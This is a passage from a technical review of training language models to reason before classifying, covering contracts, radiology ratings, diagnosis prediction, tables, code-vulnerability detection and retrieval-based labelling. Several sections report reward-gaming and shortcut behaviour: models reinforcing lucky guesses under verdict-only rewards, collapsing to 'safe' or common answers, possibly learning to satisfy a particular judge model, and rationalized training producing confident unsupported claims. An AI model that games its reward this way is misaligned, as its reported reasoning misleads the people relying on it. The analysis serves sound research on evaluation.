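EXTC's explanations scored higher than the excerpted fragments by 1.05 points on contracts, 0.47 on reviews and 0.95 on readmission. These are large gaps on a five-point scale, but part of each comes from the format, since excerpts alone don't include the reasoning that connects them to a conclusion. The comparison with GPT-4.1 mini's prompted reasoning is fairer because both are written as prose. EXTC leads in that comparison by 0.17, 0.26 and 0.73 points, so only the readmission gain is large, and nearly all of it came from distillation.

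A second measure gives only partly the same result. A small fact-checking model estimates how likely it is that the evidence supports each sentence of the explanation, and the score is the average of these estimates. On contracts, EXTC scored 0.599 and the head's fragments 0.243. On readmission, EXTC scored 0.057, close to the fragments' 0.051, while GPT-4.1 mini with the rulebook scored 0.178. Zhou and colleagues point out that the prompted model lists the risk factors in each rule, which closely match the evidence, whereas the distilled model writes 44% less and more directly.

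EXTC's advantage in explanations also depends on long documents. On LIAR, a set of short political statements to classify as true or false, the judge scored the head's fragments 3.56 and EXTC's reasoning 3.21. EXTC still classified slightly better, with a macro-F1 of 0.653 against the head's 0.637.

Neither measure tests whether the written reasoning led to the label. An explanation that fits the evidence scores high even if the model would have chosen the same label without it. Such an explanation may still help a lawyer or doctor see where to look in the document.

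### Supplying evidence and rewarding reasoning

EXTC's reinforcement learning uses a label-only reward. Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, tested what happens when the reward also checks the reasoning. Their task is to judge whether a scan suits a patient's condition. The American College of Radiology publishes expert ratings ("usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate") with written justifications, and the researchers took about 1,800 ratings covering 30 conditions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO in four versions, all of which write reasoning before the answer:

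- The first version earns rewards only for the right label and the right format.
- The second has the same rewards but also sees condensed abstracts of the studies that the guideline cites.
- The third adds a reward from a small language model, which compares the reasoning with the experts' justification.
- The fourth replaces that judge with a similarity score. For each sentence of the experts' reasoning, a program finds the most similar sentence in the model's answer, and the reward is the average of these similarities if the label is right and zero if it is wrong.

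If the experts gave three reasons and the best matches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, a correct answer earns 0.7. This scoring method is one way to build a root-cause reward without checking every answer by hand. The table shows macro-F1 on held-out ratings for the 30 conditions and on four conditions that were not in training.

| Model | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, label and format rewards | 33.5 | 31.0 |
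| With cited evidence | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| With evidence and judged reasoning | 52.7 | 46.6 |
| With evidence and similarity reward | 51.6 | 44.5 |
| Fine-tuning on labels only | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no training | 47.0 | 51.7 |

On familiar conditions, adding the evidence raised the score by 12.1 points, and rewarding the reasoning raised it by another 6 to 7. The first version's score was very low. About 64% of the ratings are "usually not appropriate", and a classifier that always gave this answer would have a macro-F1 of about 26. The first version therefore shows how badly a label-only reward can do on specialist material, but it is a weak baseline for measuring gains.

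On new conditions, the lead of reasoning rewards over label-only fine-tuning shrinks from 15 or 16 points to between 1 and 3, and the much larger untrained model beats all the fine-tuned versions. When the system searched the medical literature for its own evidence instead of using the guideline's citations, the two versions with reasoning rewards scored 43.8 and 45.9. Four conditions are too few to rank methods this close.

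A graded reward also helps when all eight answers to a question are correct. A label-only reward then gives the model nothing to learn from, but the similarity reward still gives a positive advantage to the answer closest to the experts' reasoning. However, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a trivial difference in wording can produce a full-sized advantage if the eight answers are otherwise alike. Sentence similarity is also a loose test of an argument, since "radiation risk outweighs the benefit" and "the benefit outweighs radiation risk" make opposite claims with the same words. Tziakouri and Menolascina acknowledge that both kinds of reasoning reward may miss logical errors.

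### When several answers are correct

The readmission model described earlier predicted "not readmitted" almost every time because its reward was unbalanced. A related collapse can happen when each input has several correct labels. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit from the coded diagnoses at earlier visits. The model samples 16 answers for each patient, each containing some reasoning and one diagnosis.

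With a plain reward of one point per correct diagnosis, 16 answers that all say "hypertension" earn as much as 16 different correct diagnoses. On the MIMIC-III hospital records, the average number of distinct correct diagnoses per group of 16 answers rose from 2.18 to 2.86 in the first 30 training steps, then fell to 1.52 by step 100 as the model settled on a few safe answers.

Zhang and colleagues' coverage reward divides the point for a correct diagnosis by the number of answers in the group that gave it. Here is an invented group of 16, with advantages from the GRPO formula:

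| Diagnosis | Answers | Plain reward | Plain advantage | Coverage reward | Coverage advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, correct | 8 | 1 | +0.67 | 1/8 | −0.24 |
| Heart failure, correct | 2 | 1 | +0.67 | 1/2 | +1.21 |
| Kidney disease, correct | 1 | 1 | +0.67 | 1 | +3.15 |
| Various wrong diagnoses | 5 | 0 | −1.48 | 0 | −0.73 |

The plain reward strengthens all the correct answers equally, so the most frequent one gains the most probability. The coverage reward makes the rarest correct diagnosis much more likely and hypertension slightly less likely, even though hypertension is correct. But it can't undo a complete collapse, because if all 16 answers are "hypertension", each earns 1/16 and every advantage is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a supervised signal that keeps the model's reasoning, replaces its answer with one of the patient's true diagnoses, and trains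 the model to produce that diagnosis.

The table shows results on MIMIC-III. Weighted F1 averages the F1 score over diagnoses, giving more weight to common ones. Recall in the top 30 is the share of a patient's true diagnoses that appear among the model's 30 highest-ranked guesses.

| Model | Weighted F1 | Recall in top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, direct answer | 25.09 | 43.85 |
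| Before reinforcement learning, reasoning first | 23.57 | 39.47 |
| Plain reward, reasoning first | 18.88 | 34.67 |
| Coverage reward, reasoning first | 25.41 | 40.27 |
| Coverage reward and supervised signal, reasoning first | 27.58 | 46.04 |
| BoxLM, the best earlier model trained on such records | 22.48 | 41.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, untrained, thinking on | 30.84 | 42.57 |

The model did worse with the plain reward than with no reinforcement learning. The coverage reward made up this loss but barely improved on the starting point, and recall was still lower than with direct answers. Most of the final gain in recall came from the supervised signal.

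Until the model had reinforcement learning, reasoning before answering made it worse, as in the previous section's text experiments. The final version beat direct answering by 2.5 points of F1 and 2.2 points of recall, but it had extra training and merges the rankings from several chains of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did not give a direct-answer model the same reinforcement learning. An untrained general model still has the best weighted F1 both here and on the newer MIMIC-IV records, while the small trained model finds more of the diagnoses.

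### Tables and decision trees

Reasoning models face their strongest competition on tables, such as a spreadsheet with one loan applicant per row. The usual tools for tables are gradient-boosted decision trees, including the popular XGBoost and CatBoost, which add up the predictions of hundreds of small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. They learn numerical thresholds directly from the data, whereas a language model reads each row as text.

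Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, used distillation to narrow the gap. For each training row, a teacher model sees the correct label, statistics for each class and 16 similar rows with a balance of labels. It writes an explanation that covers the row itself, how it compares with the whole dataset and how it differs from its neighbours. A small model then learns to write that explanation and the label from the row alone. These are F1 scores on the four classification tasks, macro-averaged where there are more than two labels:

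| Model | Income | Loan default | Diabetic readmission | Dating profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.0 | 29.8 | 42.7 | 58.8 |
| CatBoost | 71.3 | 28.1 | 42.8 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.9 | 20.4 | 6.1 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with statistics and similar rows | 65.5 | 26.0 | 36.6 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled | 65.7 | 26.3 | 33.4 | 55.6 |

Distillation improved the small model on all four tasks, but it still scored below the trees on each. Only a larger student, Gemma 3 27B, beat the trees, and only on the dating profiles, where it scored 59.7. The trees had 50 rounds of tuning per dataset and the language models had no systematic tuning, so tuning the language models could narrow the gap.

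The fourth row is more surprising because putting the statistics and similar rows into the untrained model's prompt did nearly as well as distillation, and better on readmission. The distilled model doesn't need this material at test time, but its teacher knows the label when it writes the explanation. Liang and colleagues warn that the teacher may justify the label with spurious correlations that the small model then learns.

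*TabXLLM* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to get closer to the performance of tree-based models. The method relies on the fact that shuffling a table's columns doesn't change the right label. The model is given each row in four column orders and writes five answers to each. Advantages are computed partly by comparing the five answers within one order (weight 0.1) and mostly by comparing all 20 (weight 0.9). Suppose the model is always right with one order and always wrong with another. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from this because it compares answers only within each order, where they all get the same reward, while the pooled comparison penalizes whatever made the model depend on the order.

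With full training data on 50 classification datasets, the 8-billion-parameter model had a mean accuracy of 84.4%. TabPFN, a neural network built for tables, had 84.1%, CatBoost 84.0% and XGBoost 82.3%. These results put a language model level with strong specialist methods, but they don't show that it is better, for three reasons:

- **Weak baseline.** XGBoost scored 66.7% on the iris flowers, an easy textbook dataset where TabPFN scored 100%. Five of the 50 datasets account for nearly all of TabXLLM's lead over XGBoost.
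- **Different test rows.** On the loan-approval data, TabXLLM's 82.26% fits 51 correct rows out of 62, and XGBoost's 69.11% fits 85 out of 123. A lead of a few tenths of a point means little if the models had different test rows.
- **Accuracy on unbalanced data.** On what appears to be a set of Taiwanese company bankruptcies, TabXLLM scored 96.77% and the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 3.23%. The two add up to 100%, as they would if one model always answered "no" and the other always answered "yes".

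The evidence for TabXLLM is stronger on new tables with few labels. On 53 datasets it had not trained on, it scored 70.2% with no examples and 75.4% with 32 examples in the prompt. CatBoost scored 74.0% after training on 32 examples, and ordinary language models scored 53% to 59% without examples. Some of TabXLLM's gain may come from learning that events such as bankruptcy are rare, which would raise accuracy without helping to identify the bankrupt companies. Cai and colleagues also did not test a version that skips the reasoning, so the gain could come from the reinforcement learning alone.

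One advantage of tables for reasoning research is that a program can check much of what the model writes. In *ReSS*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) train a single decision tree, then have a language model turn the tree's path for each correctly classified row into prose. For example, "age over 26.5, body mass index over 9.625" becomes part of a medical argument. A second model learns from these arguments. To test it, they count the reasoning steps that cite features or values not in the row. They also replace every feature the reasoning doesn't mention with "unknown" and check whether the prediction is still accurate. This comes closer than EXTC's judge scores to testing how the classifier decides. They report gains of up to 10% over decision trees and standard fine-tuning, but a single tree is a much weaker baseline than boosted trees.

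*MERIT* (2026) builds such checks into the reward for answering questions and checking claims about tables in images. The right answer has a weight of 1, and the cited evidence, calculations and format have 0.5 each. A program looks up every cell the model cites, by position and by value. It also runs each calculation, compares the result with a verified reference, and requires every number to come from a cited cell or an earlier step. A model that guesses the right label therefore earns less than one that reads the right cells, but the training questions need reference calculations.

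## Does reasoning training help models find the real flaw in code?

Code lets researchers test a classifier's reasoning more strictly than contracts or discharge summaries do. When developers repair a security flaw, they usually publish what was wrong and which lines they changed. That record provides the true reason for the label and a nearly identical version of the function with the opposite label. On such pairs, reasoning training nearly tripled a small model's score when the reward depended on finding the recorded flaw. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right verdict left the model worse than before training.

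### Patched twins and the pairwise score

Vulnerability detection means deciding whether code contains a security flaw. The patched version of a flawed function often differs from the original by one added line, such as a check that a length is within bounds. Both versions have the same function name, coding style and risky-looking library calls, so a classifier that relies on those cues gives them the same label and gets one wrong. Security patches thus provide the kind of small, label-changing edits that Gardner and colleagues had experts write.

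Ordinary scores don't show whether a classifier can tell a flawed function from its twin. If a classifier flags all 200 functions in a test set of 100 pairs, it hasn't separated any pair, but its recall is 100%, its precision is 50% and its F1 score is 0.67.

Li and colleagues, whose code experiments came up earlier in connection with filtering and warm-up, therefore score pairs. The model answers eight times about the flawed version and eight times about the patched one, which gives eight answer pairs for each pair of functions. The pairwise score is the share of answer pairs that are right on both sides:

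P-Pass@1 = (1 / 8N) × Σ_i Σ_j p_ij

N is the number of function pairs, and p_ij is 1 if the model got both versions of pair i right on attempt j, and 0 otherwise. If the score used only yes-or-no verdicts, a classifier that flagged everything would get 0% and random guessing would average 25%.

Li and colleagues require the model to explain the true cause of the flaw in the unpatched code, not just say whether the code is flawed. A second language model judges the explanation against the public description of the flaw and the repair, so blind guessing scores close to zero. On the patched version, the model passes if it reports nothing or reports only flaws with a different cause, because the repair is only known to have removed one flaw. This rule is generous because the model loses no points for false alarms about other flaws.

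The data come from 775 C and C++ projects and cover 179 flaw types. Each function comes with surrounding code, such as type definitions and the functions it calls, and the average input is about 2,200 tokens. The split is by date, with 985 pairs for testing.

### Scores before and after training

Li and colleagues built OpenVul by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and then applying GRPO with a reward that checks the model's reasoning. For comparison, they trained the same base model with MARCO, another team's GRPO method whose reward depends mainly on the verdict. The table shows the percentage of answer pairs in each category.

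| Model | Both right | Flaw found in neither version | Flaw found in both versions | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.45 | 87.61 | 1.18 | 3.76 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14.95 | 79.70 | 2.39 | 2.97 |
| MARCO, label-only reward | 11.52 | 85.51 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| OpenVul, reasoning checked | 21.08 | 68.91 | 4.94 | 5.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 21.55 | 69.37 | 3.48 | 5.61 |
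| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.50 | 71.95 | 3.59 | 1.95 |

OpenVul nearly matches its teacher and scores higher than much larger models from 2025, including Qwen3-235B (16.26) and OpenAI's o4-mini (15.98). It still fails on about four in five answer pairs, mostly because it misses the flaw altogether.

The columns also show that reinforcement learning made the model find more flaws but report more that a developer had already removed. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model named the recorded flaw in 17.3% of its answers about flawed functions and 5.4% of its answers about patched ones. After reinforcement learning, OpenVul's rates were 26.0% (21.08 + 4.94) and 10.0% (4.94 + 5.08). DeepSeek-V3.1 finds the recorded flaw just as often, at 26.1%, with about half as many false alarms on the patched functions.

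Reinforcement learning also widened the range of flaws the model could find, whereas *DeepSeekMath* found no such effect in maths. The share of pairs the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 34.62% after supervised fine-tuning to 47.01%. On any one attempt, though, it still missed more than half of the flaws it was capable of finding.

These results don't isolate the effect of the written reasoning, because the only model that Li and colleagues trained without the teacher's reasoning also learned from a weaker set of examples, described below, and had no reinforcement learning. The table therefore compares ways of training a reasoning model.

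### What the reward has to check

They compared four rewards, from the crudest to the most detailed:

- The verdict reward gives +1 if the model correctly says whether the function is flawed, and −1 otherwise.
- The type reward gives +1 if the model names the right type of flaw in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses, or a closely related entry.
- The root-cause reward gives +1 if a judge model finds that the explanation matches the recorded cause.
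- The specification reward scores three separate parts of the answer against a checklist written for that function.

The two cruder rewards failed in different ways. Training with the verdict reward reinforced lucky guesses and left the model performing worse than before. Such guesses can be common. In an audit of 400 answers that the untrained Qwen3-4B gave about flawed functions, the model correctly called 138 of the functions flawed but named the wrong type of flaw for 122 of them (88.4%). Nine of the 16 answers with the right type (56.3%) gave a cause unrelated to the real one, while 6.6% of the answers with the wrong type described the right cause.

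By these counts, about 15 of the 138 correct verdicts came with the true cause. A reward based only on the verdict would have rewarded the other 123 equally, reinforcing about eight unsound arguments for each sound one. The proportion should be better after fine-tuning, when reinforcement learning begins, but both kinds of answer would still receive the same reward.

Checking the type of flaw as well is not enough, since nine of the 16 answers that named the right type still gave the wrong cause. Training with the type reward failed in a different way. The score fell sharply as the model learned to call nearly everything safe, which is correct for half of the training functions and requires no analysis, whereas naming the right type of flaw is hard.

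Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, ran into the same problem with a 7-billion-parameter model. Their reward gave the most points for the right verdict and flaw type, fewer for the verdict alone and fewer still for a wrong answer. When they trained only on functions that their teacher models had failed on, the model missed far more flaws than before. They attribute this to groups of answers that all earn the same reward. If every answer about a flawed function is equally wrong, the rewards don't push the model back towards looking for flaws, while answers that call code safe keep earning rewards on functions that are safe. The readmission model that stopped predicting readmission drifted in a similar way, although the cause there was an unbalanced sample, and Li and colleagues' training data were balanced.

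The specification reward divides the credit as follows:

R = 0.4 × type + 0.2 × location + 0.4 × reasoning

The type part is +1 or −1. The location part depends on whether the answer points to the code that causes the flaw, and the reasoning part depends on whether it explains both the cause and the consequence. Each of these two parts is scored 1, 0.5 or 0. Suppose an answer names the right type, mentions the right variable but not the right line, and explains which check is missing but not what follows from its absence. It scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.7, while a complete answer scores 1. The verdict and type rewards would give both answers the same score, but this finer scale can separate answers that are all broadly right, as the graded reward for radiology ratings can.

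OpenVul's 21.08 comes from the specification reward. With the simpler root-cause reward, which Li and colleagues use as their default, unfiltered training reached 18.8 to 18.9. Most of the benefit therefore comes from checking the cause, and the detailed checklist adds about two points. The checklist also requires a language model to write one for every training function in advance.

MARCO's 11.52 fits this account, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of four rewards because MARCO is a complete method and may differ from OpenVul in more than its reward. That comparison appears only as a chart of scores during training.

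A reward that checks reasoning depends on a judge model, which can also rely on pattern matching. Li and colleagues checked three judge models by hand on 400 answers. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 of them, mostly because the answer named a similar type of flaw and the judge didn't examine the argument behind it. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge they chose, made one mistake. Since this model supplied both the reward and the test scores, OpenVul might have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. This looks unlikely, because a different judge of similar size, Qwen3.5-122B, scored OpenVul at 20.89.

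### Reasoning written with the answer in view

The warm-up needs examples of good reasoning, which a teacher can produce in two ways. In rejection sampling, the teacher sees only the code and makes several attempts, and the researchers keep the correct ones. In rationalization, the teacher also sees the answer and writes an argument that leads to it. Rationalization has the advantage of producing an example for every function, including the hard ones that the teacher would never solve unaided.

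Li and colleagues tried both methods with DeepSeek-R1. For rationalization, they gave the model the type of flaw, its public description, the developer's note and the changed lines. They told it to write as if it were auditing the code without this information, and never to mention it.

The model trained by rejection sampling had a pairwise score three times that of the rationalized version (a relative gain of 201.7%). If the rejection-sampling model is the one that scored 14.95, the rationalized version scored about 5, below the untrained model's 7.45. When given new code, the rationalized version cited catalogue numbers of known flaws, or types of flaw, that had nothing to do with that code.

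This is less surprising given how the training works. The teacher's argument presents facts from the answer sheet as if they were deduced from the code. The small model gets the code without the answer sheet, but it is still trained to reproduce those facts. Where the code doesn't imply them, the model can lower its loss only by learning which specific claims tend to appear in such arguments and stating them confidently. At test time, it makes the same sort of claims about code that doesn't support them.

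Training only on the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning, raised the rationalized model's score by 37%, but it was still far behind. Two other published rationalization methods, R2VUL and ReVD, scored 5.36 and 4.63 when Li and colleagues applied them to the same base model, both below the untrained model's score. Li and colleagues blame the rationalized data, although these methods differ from theirs in other ways.

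The result casts doubt on other distillation methods in which the teacher knows the label, such as the one that Liang and colleagues used for tables. The harm may be smaller for tables, because a table row contains most of what the explanation refers to, whereas in code the deciding fact is often in another function that the model can't see.

Rejection sampling has a drawback, as it did for EXTC, because the small model trains on few examples of the hardest flaws before reinforcement learning starts.

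### VulnLLM-R and the test of unseen flaws

Nie and colleagues make the strongest claim for reasoning. They argue that earlier detectors match learned patterns, whereas a model that writes out its analysis can follow what a program does and so generalise to unseen flaws.

Their training uses only distillation. Two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, each try every function eight times, and the researchers keep the shortest reasoning that ends in the right answer. When every attempt fails, the researchers ask again with hand-written advice about that type of flaw. The 73 pieces of advice cover 19 types and produced about 30% more usable examples. The advice does not appear in the small model's training prompts. The model then trains a second time on summaries of the reasoning, which shortens its answers.

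On Nie and colleagues' own test data, VulnLLM-R beat both of its teachers as well as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also trained the same base model to give its answer directly, and to learn from the teachers' raw reasoning without the filtering, advice or summaries. These are the F1 scores:

| Test functions | VulnLLM-R | Direct answer | Raw reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, all flaw types | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.675 |
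| Python, types not in training | 0.719 | 0.497 | 0.580 |
| C, all flaw types | 0.737 | 0.784 | 0.570 |
| C, types not in training | 0.776 | 0.683 | 0.359 |
| Java, a language not in training | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.690 |

Nie and colleagues write that the reasoning model is better, but in this table the direct model does better on the full Python and C sets and worse on the unfamiliar flaws and on Java. A classifier that had learned what familiar flaws look like would produce this pattern, so the table is some of the best evidence that written reasoning can reduce a model's dependence on surface cues.

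The evidence has weaknesses. The Python test set has 142 functions, and only six of its 24 flaw types are new, so the drop from 0.797 to 0.497 is probably based on a few dozen cases. The Java functions all come from Juliet, a collection of purpose-built test programs. The training data include Juliet programs in C and C++, so the Java test may be more familiar to the model than it sounds. The model trained on raw reasoning did worse than the direct model in four of the five rows, so reasoning helped only after Nie and colleagues carefully cleaned it up.

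### Why VulnLLM-R scored 5.08 on the other test

Li and colleagues ran VulnLLM-R on their own pairs, where it scored 5.08, lower than the untrained Qwen3-4B. It named the recorded flaw in only about 7% of its answers about flawed functions. Several differences between the two tests help explain why the model did so well on one and so badly on the other.

Nie and colleagues count an answer as correct if it gives the right type of flaw, whereas Li and colleagues require the right cause. In Li and colleagues' audit, more than half of the answers that gave the right type did not give the right cause, although those answers came from a weaker model.

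The functions also differ. Nie and colleagues removed functions that lacked the context needed for a judgement and flaw types whose labels were mostly wrong. Their C and C++ function tests cover 45 flaw types, while OpenVul's data covers 179. Their safe examples include functions that never needed repair, which are easier to tell from flawed code than patched versions of the flawed functions are. They also score each function separately, so a model can earn a good F1 without classifying both functions in any pair correctly.

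OpenVul also trained on about 15,600 functions from the same collection as its test, whereas VulnLLM-R had seen neither that collection nor its prompts. VulnLLM-R normally queries the model four times to shortlist possible flaw types before deciding, and Li and colleagues don't mention using this procedure. Part of the gap between 5.08 and 21.08 therefore reflects OpenVul's familiarity with the test, but that can't explain why VulnLLM-R scored below an untrained model with fewer parameters. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is how Nie and colleagues filtered the teachers' reasoning, accepting any trace that ended in the right flaw type.

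The reverse experiment, OpenVul on VulnLLM-R's test set, would show how much of the difference comes from the test. Neither team has published it.

Patched twins can also cause problems as training data. When Nie and colleagues used them as the only safe examples in an early attempt, the model learned shortcuts. They suggest that the twins are too similar to the flawed versions, often differing by a single added line. A model could then learn that such a line means "safe" without working out whether it prevents anything. Their remedy was to add ordinary functions to the safe examples. Some patches are also faulty. In one pair from PrimeVul, a widely used collection of flawed and repaired C and C++ functions, the "safe" version was an intermediate repair that had introduced a new flaw.

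### Classifying from the model's internal state

Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose an alternative to written reasoning. They argue that a language model's internal state already contains signs of a flaw, but that these are faint compared with everything else the model represents about the code. In the models they measured, the flaw signal was clearest in the middle layers. In the deep layers, it was less than 5% as large as the general signal.

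SAGE leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network on the internal state at each layer. The network rewrites the state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and at the same time learns to predict the label without generating any text. About 220 entries in the list were enough to recover 95% of the classifier's best performance.

The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. It is not inflated when safe functions vastly outnumber flawed ones. The third collection, PreciseBugs, covers 13 programming languages, and all its test cases date from after January 2023.

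| Model | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.127 | 0.091 | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.118 | 0.083 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.183 | 0.143 | 0.028 |
| SAGE, best of four small models | 0.787 | 0.238 | 0.118 |

On PrimeVul, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 85% of the flawed functions, but fewer than 5% of its flags were correct. The test has 44 safe functions for every flawed one, so if a model flagged every function, about 2% of its flags would be correct.

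The comparison favours SAGE because it was trained on thousands of labelled functions from the same collections, whereas the three large models only received a prompt. PrimeVul and BigVul also consist of single functions without the surrounding code, and Nie and colleagues found that many PrimeVul functions can't be judged without it. Reasoning about what a function does can't make up for missing facts, but a trained classifier can learn what flawed functions in a particular collection tend to look like.

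SAGE scores much lower on PrimeVul and PreciseBugs than on BigVul. Shan and colleagues attribute this to attack types missing from the underlying models' pre-training data. The classifier may also have learned patterns specific to BigVul, and their tests don't rule that out. They don't score vulnerable functions and their patched versions as pairs, and a classifier that outputs only a label can't show which flaw it found. A correct explanation would also be more useful than a label to a developer who has to repair the code.

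### Searching whole projects

In practice, a detector must find flaws without being pointed to a suspicious function. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested eleven tools on entire code bases. Five were research tools that combine a language model with conventional program analysis. Four were traditional analysers, which apply fixed rules without a language model. The other two, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, were general coding agents that can search files and run commands.

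The first test used 265 known flaws of eight types. In the second, the tools searched for unknown flaws in current versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel. The table compares the agents with CodeQL, a traditional analyser widely used in industry.

| Tool | Known C/C++ flaws found, of 110 | Known Java flaws found, of 155 | Warnings in current projects | False alarms |
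|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66 | 99 | 44 | 9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 127 | 131 | 103 |
| CodeQL | 15 | 22 | 6,874 | 704 of 829 checked |

Codex and Claude Code found several times as many known flaws as CodeQL. In current projects, 35 of Codex's 44 warnings identified real flaws. Claude Code found more of the known Java flaws but raised far more false alarms. Li, Jiang and colleagues note that Codex made about 32 tool calls for each warning and Claude Code about 21, and suggest that the extra checking accounts for much of the difference.

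The researchers used Codex itself to decide which warnings were real, which could make Codex look better than it is. They checked 621 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 94%. For each tool in each project, they checked up to five real flaws and five false alarms. Codex never reported more than six warnings in a project, so the check should have covered nearly all of its own reports.

These results look much better than the pairwise scores, but the two can't be compared directly. An agent can open any file it needs and take many steps, while OpenVul gets one fixed extract. The project test covers only eight types of known flaw, and the agents were told which type to look for. That test also counts a flaw as found if the tool points to the right place in the code, whether or not it would also flag the patched version.

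GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest models in any of these studies, and stronger ones have since replaced both. The scores for OpenVul and its competitors are therefore better evidence of how to train a small model than of what the best systems of late 2026 can find.

How a tool uses its model mattered as much as the model. RepoAudit, one of the research tools, found two of the 110 C and C++ flaws with GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 with the same model. RepoAudit follows a fixed sequence of prompts and looks for a fixed list of operations, such as the standard functions that reserve and release memory. Large projects often write their own versions of these functions, and a tool that doesn't recognise them misses flaws that involve them. Replacing the research tools' original models with GPT-5.4 barely changed how many flaws they found, though it often reduced their false alarms.

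Li, Jiang and colleagues also sorted 5,896 false alarms by cause. In 63% of them, the tool had misjudged a harmless point in the code as relevant to the flaw, though a single tool, IRIS with GPT-4, produced almost half of these. In one clear case of shallow matching, a variable was named "new", which is also the C++ keyword for reserving memory. The model took the variable for a possibly empty pointer to newly reserved memory and kept to that reading throughout its analysis.

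Another 15% of the false alarms came from stopping too early when following the code from one function to another. For example, Claude Code reported that a function in the Linux kernel could return without releasing memory it had reserved. The function does return early, and the reasoning about it was sound, but Claude Code missed that the calling function detects the failure and releases the memory.

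Supplying missing facts can help tools find many more flaws. For the 50 memory leaks among the known flaws, Li, Jiang and colleagues gave four of the tools a list of each project's own functions for allocating and freeing memory, and changed nothing else. Codex went from finding 34 leaks to 45, Claude Code from 40 to 48, RepoAudit from none to 24, and CodeQL, which does no reasoning in words, from three to 28.

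## What should be retrieved for a classifier: similar cases, label definitions or rules?

Coding agents found more memory leaks once they had a list of each project's memory functions, because the list supplied a fact they lacked. A classifier often lacks less definite information about where the people who wrote the labels drew the line between two similar ones. Developers can supply this as labelled cases that resemble the input, written definitions of the labels, or rules for telling two labels apart. Similar cases often raise accuracy a good deal, though largely because their labels are already good guesses for the input. Definitions influence the model less than one would expect, and rules help most with labels the model tends to confuse. Where clean labelled data are plentiful, a fine-tuned encoder (a model such as BERT that reads text and scores the labels without generating text)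 usually still performs better.

### One sentence and its eight neighbours

A program retrieves similar cases by comparing the input's vector with the stored vectors of labelled examples, as in He and colleagues' experiments. It ranks the examples by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and puts the top k into the prompt with their labels. The prompt may also contain label definitions. The language model then writes a label for the input.

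The program can also search over labels, comparing the input with a description of each one and keeping the closest labels as a shortlist.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, print one such prompt in full. The task is to sort sentences from party manifestos into 49 policy categories, and the sentence is "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." The search returned these eight sentences, all from the same Welsh party:

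| Rank | Subject of the retrieved sentence | Its label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A successful Welsh economy for everybody | Economic growth |
| 2 | More people in work, with better pay | Labour groups |
| 3 | Everybody paying a fair share of tax | Equality |
| 4 | Sharing wealth more fairly within the UK | Market regulation |
| 5 | The best chances in life for people | Equality |
| 6 | Everybody getting involved | Civic-mindedness |
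| 7 | Children reaching their full potential | Civic-mindedness |
| 8 | The needs of pensioners | Welfare |

The human coder had chosen "market regulation". Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered "economic growth", the label of the nearest neighbour. The labels are easy to confuse here because the sentence mentions growth, but only as background to a point about who should gain from it. The prompt included the neighbour that makes the same point, ranked fourth, and the definition of the right label. A majority vote among the neighbours would also have failed, because equality and civic-mindedness tie at two each and equality wins the tie on similarity.

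So the search matched the topic and the party's name more than the argument, and the model then chose the same label as the top result. One case can't show that the model copied the label, but the wider results suggest that it did.

### How much of the gain is the neighbours' vote?

Mishra and colleagues ran the same comparison on manifestos, on American news reports of protests and on reports of political violence in Pakistan. To see what the language model adds, they also dropped it and let the retrieved examples vote. These are weighted F1 scores for Mistral-7B:

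| Method | Protests, 5 labels | Violence, 12 labels | Manifestos, 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.658 | 0.548 | 0.404 |
| Similar examples only | 0.710 | 0.778 | 0.555 |
| Definitions and similar examples | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.551 |
| Vote of the same examples, no language model | 0.649 | 0.760 | 0.515 |

Adding similar examples to the definitions produced large gains on violence and manifestos. The vote alone achieved 93% of the gain on violence and 75% on manifestos. Once the examples were in the prompt, adding the definitions did not help this model. Random examples did worse than similar ones in every comparison.

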